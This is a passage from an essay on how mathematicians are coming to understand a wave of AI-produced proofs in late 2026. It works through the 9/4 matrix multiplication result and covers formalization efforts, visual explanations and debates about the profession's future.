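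On 27 October, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit method. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a self-contained one that doesn't require the asymptotic spectrum. Its central trick is simple enough to try on small numbers.

Suppose you want to multiply 3 by each of 2, 5, 4 and 7. Pack the four numbers into two polynomials, 2 + (7 − 5)*z* and 5 − 4*z*. Multiply both by 3, which gives 6 + 6*z* and 15 − 12*z*. Then multiply the second result by *z* and add it to the first:

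$$
(6+6z)+z(15-12z)=6+21z-12z^2.
$$

You can read off 3 × 2 = 6, 3 × 7 = 21 and 3 × 4 = 12, and the 15 in the second result is 3 × 5. The 5 has opposite signs in the two polynomials, so it cancels in the sum and leaves an empty place for the 7.

This toy case saves nothing, since two polynomials with two coefficients each still need four multiplications. The saving comes with longer polynomials. There, *c* multiplications do the work of *c* + 2 (for one of the products, they give only the middle coefficients), and each packed polynomial is just one coefficient longer than before. If the polynomials have *L* coefficients and *c* = 3*L*, the number of products grows by a factor of 1 + 2/*c* and the length by 1 + 3/*c*. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and along all three dimensions of the matrix product. For each *c* he can get any exponent above

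$$
\frac32\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac2c\right)}.
$$

As *c* grows, the fraction with the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4. It is 2.367 at *c* = 10, which beats the August record, and 2.261 at *c* = 100. The constants are so large that nobody will run the method, but a reader who follows this calculation can explain where the 9/4 comes from.

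Amanov and colleagues also include this trick among their five ingredients, in a form where one multiplication replaces three smaller ones. Two groups of readers therefore agreed on the main idea, whereas in February Litt had often found the main ideas of AI proofs unclear. On 9 November Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced the asymptotic spectrum with a variant of an older tool by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Other researchers were soon using these accounts. *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model* (2026) cites the papers by Pass and by Amanov and colleagues alongside OpenAI's own.

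| Date | Step | Days after the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October | Amanov and colleagues explain the proof and extend it to every field | 16 |
| 27 October | Shpilka gives an explicit algorithm | 21 |
| 30 October | Pass gives an elementary, self-contained one | 24 |
| 9 November | Doğan and colleagues find a more direct route | 34 |
| 24 November | OpenAI proves that no method beats 9/4 | 49 |

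This went well partly because the problem was famous and the proof built on a theory that experts already knew. Lean had also confirmed the theorem, so nobody risked spending weeks on a false result.

### November's lower bound and the result inside it

The explanations raised the question of whether the exponent could go below 9/4. Amanov and colleagues had proved that no combination of their five ingredients can achieve this. Pass worked out how good a packing would have to be to bring the exponent down towards 2, and someone could have spent years looking for one.

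Twenty-five days after Pass's paper, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that *ω* is exactly 9/4, so no such packing exists. Maier explains that if a method beat 9/4 by some fixed margin, you could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. The networks would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, which is a contradiction.

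Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed while reading the paper that this separate theorem leads to a lower bound for ordinary circuits. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) recounts this from New Scientist's report of 4 December. A circuit that checks whether *n* items are all different needs at least about *n* times some power of log *n* gates. Since the 1970s, researchers had only proved bounds proportional to *n* for problems like this. Better bounds of this type are one route to settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the circuit bound. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the Lean proof and added a formal link from the networks to circuits (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

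Two people read a machine proof for ten days and found something that its publisher had missed, which is the best support I know of for Ngô's advice to study such proofs as data. Zamir also called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated", and said that researchers don't yet understand how the model reached the bound. People had written four accounts of the October theorem within five weeks, but its companion may take much longer.

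### Looking for reusable ideas

Most of the October papers will not get that kind of attention. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) tried a less laborious approach. An AI model read the papers on 38 of the 372 problems, usually picked out up to three "instruments" (new lemmas, constructions or methods) from each proof, and searched the literature for earlier versions of them.

Some of the tools were old theorems used in unexpected places. One proof uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to show that Thompson's group *F*, a much-studied group, is not amenable. Xie also used a lemma from a paper on circuits of depth three to prove a new lower bound at every fixed depth. Half of absorbing a proof is being able to use its ideas elsewhere, so this reuse is evidence that the method can work.

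This evidence is weak, though, because Xie chose the 38 problems for their prominence, didn't verify the proofs and treats the judgments about novelty as provisional. He found no new theory on the scale of the great twentieth-century ones. A list of instruments is most useful for deciding what to read first.

### Asking a model to explain

Moshkovitz had to question GPT-6 Astra to understand the Unique Games paper, and Pass also used it extensively to study OpenAI's matrix paper. Both were using it to interpret another model's proof, because the internal model that wrote the October papers wasn't available to outsiders.

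A record of how the internal model reached its results would have helped. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published its prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the other results, readers have to work out for themselves which simpler ideas fail.

### Drawing the mathematics

In October GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Ioannis Tsiokos, found a shape called Chair44. Copies of it fill three-dimensional space without gaps, but never in a pattern that repeats. It was the first single three-dimensional shape with this property. Tsiokos shared a 61-page paper and said he understood the intuitive geometric argument but not the mathematics.

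Chaim Goodman-Strauss then reduced the argument to eight pages, built around a diagram of arrows that have to match where tiles meet. Stange and Harriss (2026), in *Illustration beyond Proof*, say that the drawing of the shape in Tsiokos's paper was a critical clue. The arrows let you see that the tiles group into larger "supertiles", which group into still larger ones, and so on forever. This gives an argument that the pattern never repeats, which you can hold in your head. If the pattern did repeat after a shift of some distance, the shift would have to carry supertiles to supertiles at every level. But at some level the supertiles are so big that one would overlap its shifted copy, which is impossible.

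Pictures can also mislead. Stange and Harriss mention early computer images of the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, which seemed to show separate pieces because the connecting threads were thinner than a pixel. They also worry that people who ask a model to write the drawing program may not understand the program either. Some proofs suit drawing far better than others, and it is hard to imagine an arrow diagram for the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof.

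### Axiom's check of a human proof

AI is also being used to translate human proofs into code that a computer can check. On 26 October the company Axiom announced a version of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups of symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification lists them all, and the human proof that the list is complete takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized the proof in 24 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, uses the word "autoformalize" for this kind of work.

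That comes to about 625 pages a day. The agents found mostly minor errors in the published arguments, so the group theorists had been right about nearly everything despite the gaps in their text. They understood the subject well enough that small mistakes didn't matter much. By contrast, mathematicians have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has no gaps, but they are still trying to understand it.

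### Letovsky's comparison with computer programs

Stan Letovsky studied a similar problem in the 1980s in his doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a computer program. He analysed what programmers said aloud while they maintained code. He also built a system that looked for familiar patterns, or motifs, in a program and replaced each with a reference to a library. He hoped this would make the program shorter and easier to understand.

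Letovsky (2026) suggests doing the same with AI proofs in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*. A long proof may have an equivalent version that people would find much easier, and he proposes size as a first guide to finding it. Size is the length of the proof, excluding the definitions and lemmas in a shared library. A proof then gets shorter if you use concepts everyone knows or name a pattern that occurs many times.

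The Jacobian counterexample is a good test. The expression 1 + *xy* keeps turning up in it, so call it *u*. Since 4 + 3*xy* = 3*u* + 1, the first polynomial becomes

$$
P=u^3z+y^2u(3u+1).
$$

This is shorter and shows some structure, but it still doesn't explain why the determinant is −2 everywhere. The one-word proof about even numbers, which is short but unhelpful, is a bigger problem for Letovsky's measure. The measure doesn't count the library a proof relies on, and leaving it out makes sense for a human reader only if that reader already understands what is in it.

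Letovsky admits that a comprehensible proof may not be an insightful one. I think size is better for ruling out overlong proofs than for defining a good one. Sernau's team cut the Riemann proof to a tiny fraction of its length, and hardly anyone would rather read the original. Among the shorter versions, though, the shortest isn't necessarily the best one to learn from.

### Litt's two essays

All these methods need people with the time and training to use them. In an August talk called *The End of Mathematics*, Daniel Litt described a future in which AI becomes much better than people at mathematics, yet human understanding of the subject stalls. It stalls because academic institutions reward people for proving theorems, which machines can now do. Litt thinks mathematicians will avoid this future, but that it may be the default if academic mathematics doesn't adapt.

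Litt's second essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), came out five days after the Navier-Stokes announcement. It gives the profession two aims, to produce and understand high-quality mathematics and to produce high-quality mathematicians. Litt imagines a very clever computer or monkey that answers the most pressing questions and writes beautiful explanations. He argues that it still wouldn't produce human understanding by itself, so there would be more need for mathematicians than ever.

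Litt wants institutions to be rebuilt around that understanding. He would keep learning seminars, chance conversations and students who knock on a professor's door, but he thinks people worry too much about saving journals, peer review and their own role as gatekeepers. His proposals depend only on the premise that mathematical text is becoming disconnected from understanding, which is hard to deny after October.

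He also warns against rewarding exposition or good questions just because AI is currently worse at them. Models improve faster than universities change, so the reason for a reform could disappear by the time a department finished it. This objection doesn't apply to Etingof and Gerovitch's blackboard examination, which is meant to find out what the candidate understands and so stays useful even if a model could give a better talk.

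In early December the organisers of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, surveyed researchers about how the conference should adapt. Aaronson advertised the survey above a guest post, Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). Braverman dislikes the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it makes mathematicians into spectators. He would rather they decided what they want to happen. Benzon's forecast has the same weakness, since how slowly people absorb the results depends partly on whether anyone pays them to do it.

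### How fast results arrive

On the day Benzon's essay appeared, djbinder (2026) published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count of how many famous open problems had been resolved. It ranks the problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

The ranking favours problems with well-known names and fields that publish a lot, so a question that is very important to a small field may not appear. Every problem counts the same, no matter how many theorems depend on it. A problem leaves the ranking as soon as it has an answer, so the count can't measure whether anyone understands the solution.

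Still, you can use it for a rough comparison. Thirty-two problems in six months is about one every six days. If each took 16 days to get its first readable account, as the matrix theorem did, about three accounts would be in progress at once. If each took two months, as the Navier-Stokes proof did, there would be about ten. A worldwide profession could manage that many if it had experts in the right fields.

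OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems on one day. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI describes 63 per cent of them (about 234) as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a similar share, about a fifth, of AI solutions to the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the past decade. So most of the new results are general proofs, which tend to contain more to learn than counterexamples do, but they also give mathematicians more to read.

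### Could AI speed up the explaining?

Benzon's forecast would be in doubt if machines could explain proofs as fast as they find them, and there are signs of this. Pass says that the main ideas in his paper are his own, but he wrote most of the text with Codex, and Claude commented on the draft. An AI system called Aristotle then formalized the results in a single run. It used about 3,600 lines of Lean, compared with OpenAI's 20,700, though OpenAI's total includes a lot of general-purpose code. Xie had the first results from his AI readings by 11 October, five days after the release.

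Moshkovitz spent weeks reading and then gave a three-hour lecture, so working out an explanation also seems to take much longer than passing it on. If a model could do most of the reading, specialists might understand such a proof in days.

But many people in her audience presumably had years of training. A better explanation doesn't give a newcomer that training. Even with Hays's weekly lessons, Benzon had to spend three months working problems. So I expect AI to prove Benzon wrong about specialists and famous theorems before it proves him wrong about everyone else.

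People also have to want to do the work of understanding AI proofs. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes the pleasure of staring at a blank sheet of paper and exploring the unknown with nothing but your mind, and expresses doubt that anyone would stay in the profession without enjoying the process. Reading a machine's proof is a different activity, and some people who loved that kind of exploration won't enjoy it.

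Aaronson is sure that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource the task" to AI models as well. In that case, the practical benefits wouldn't have to wait for people to understand the results.
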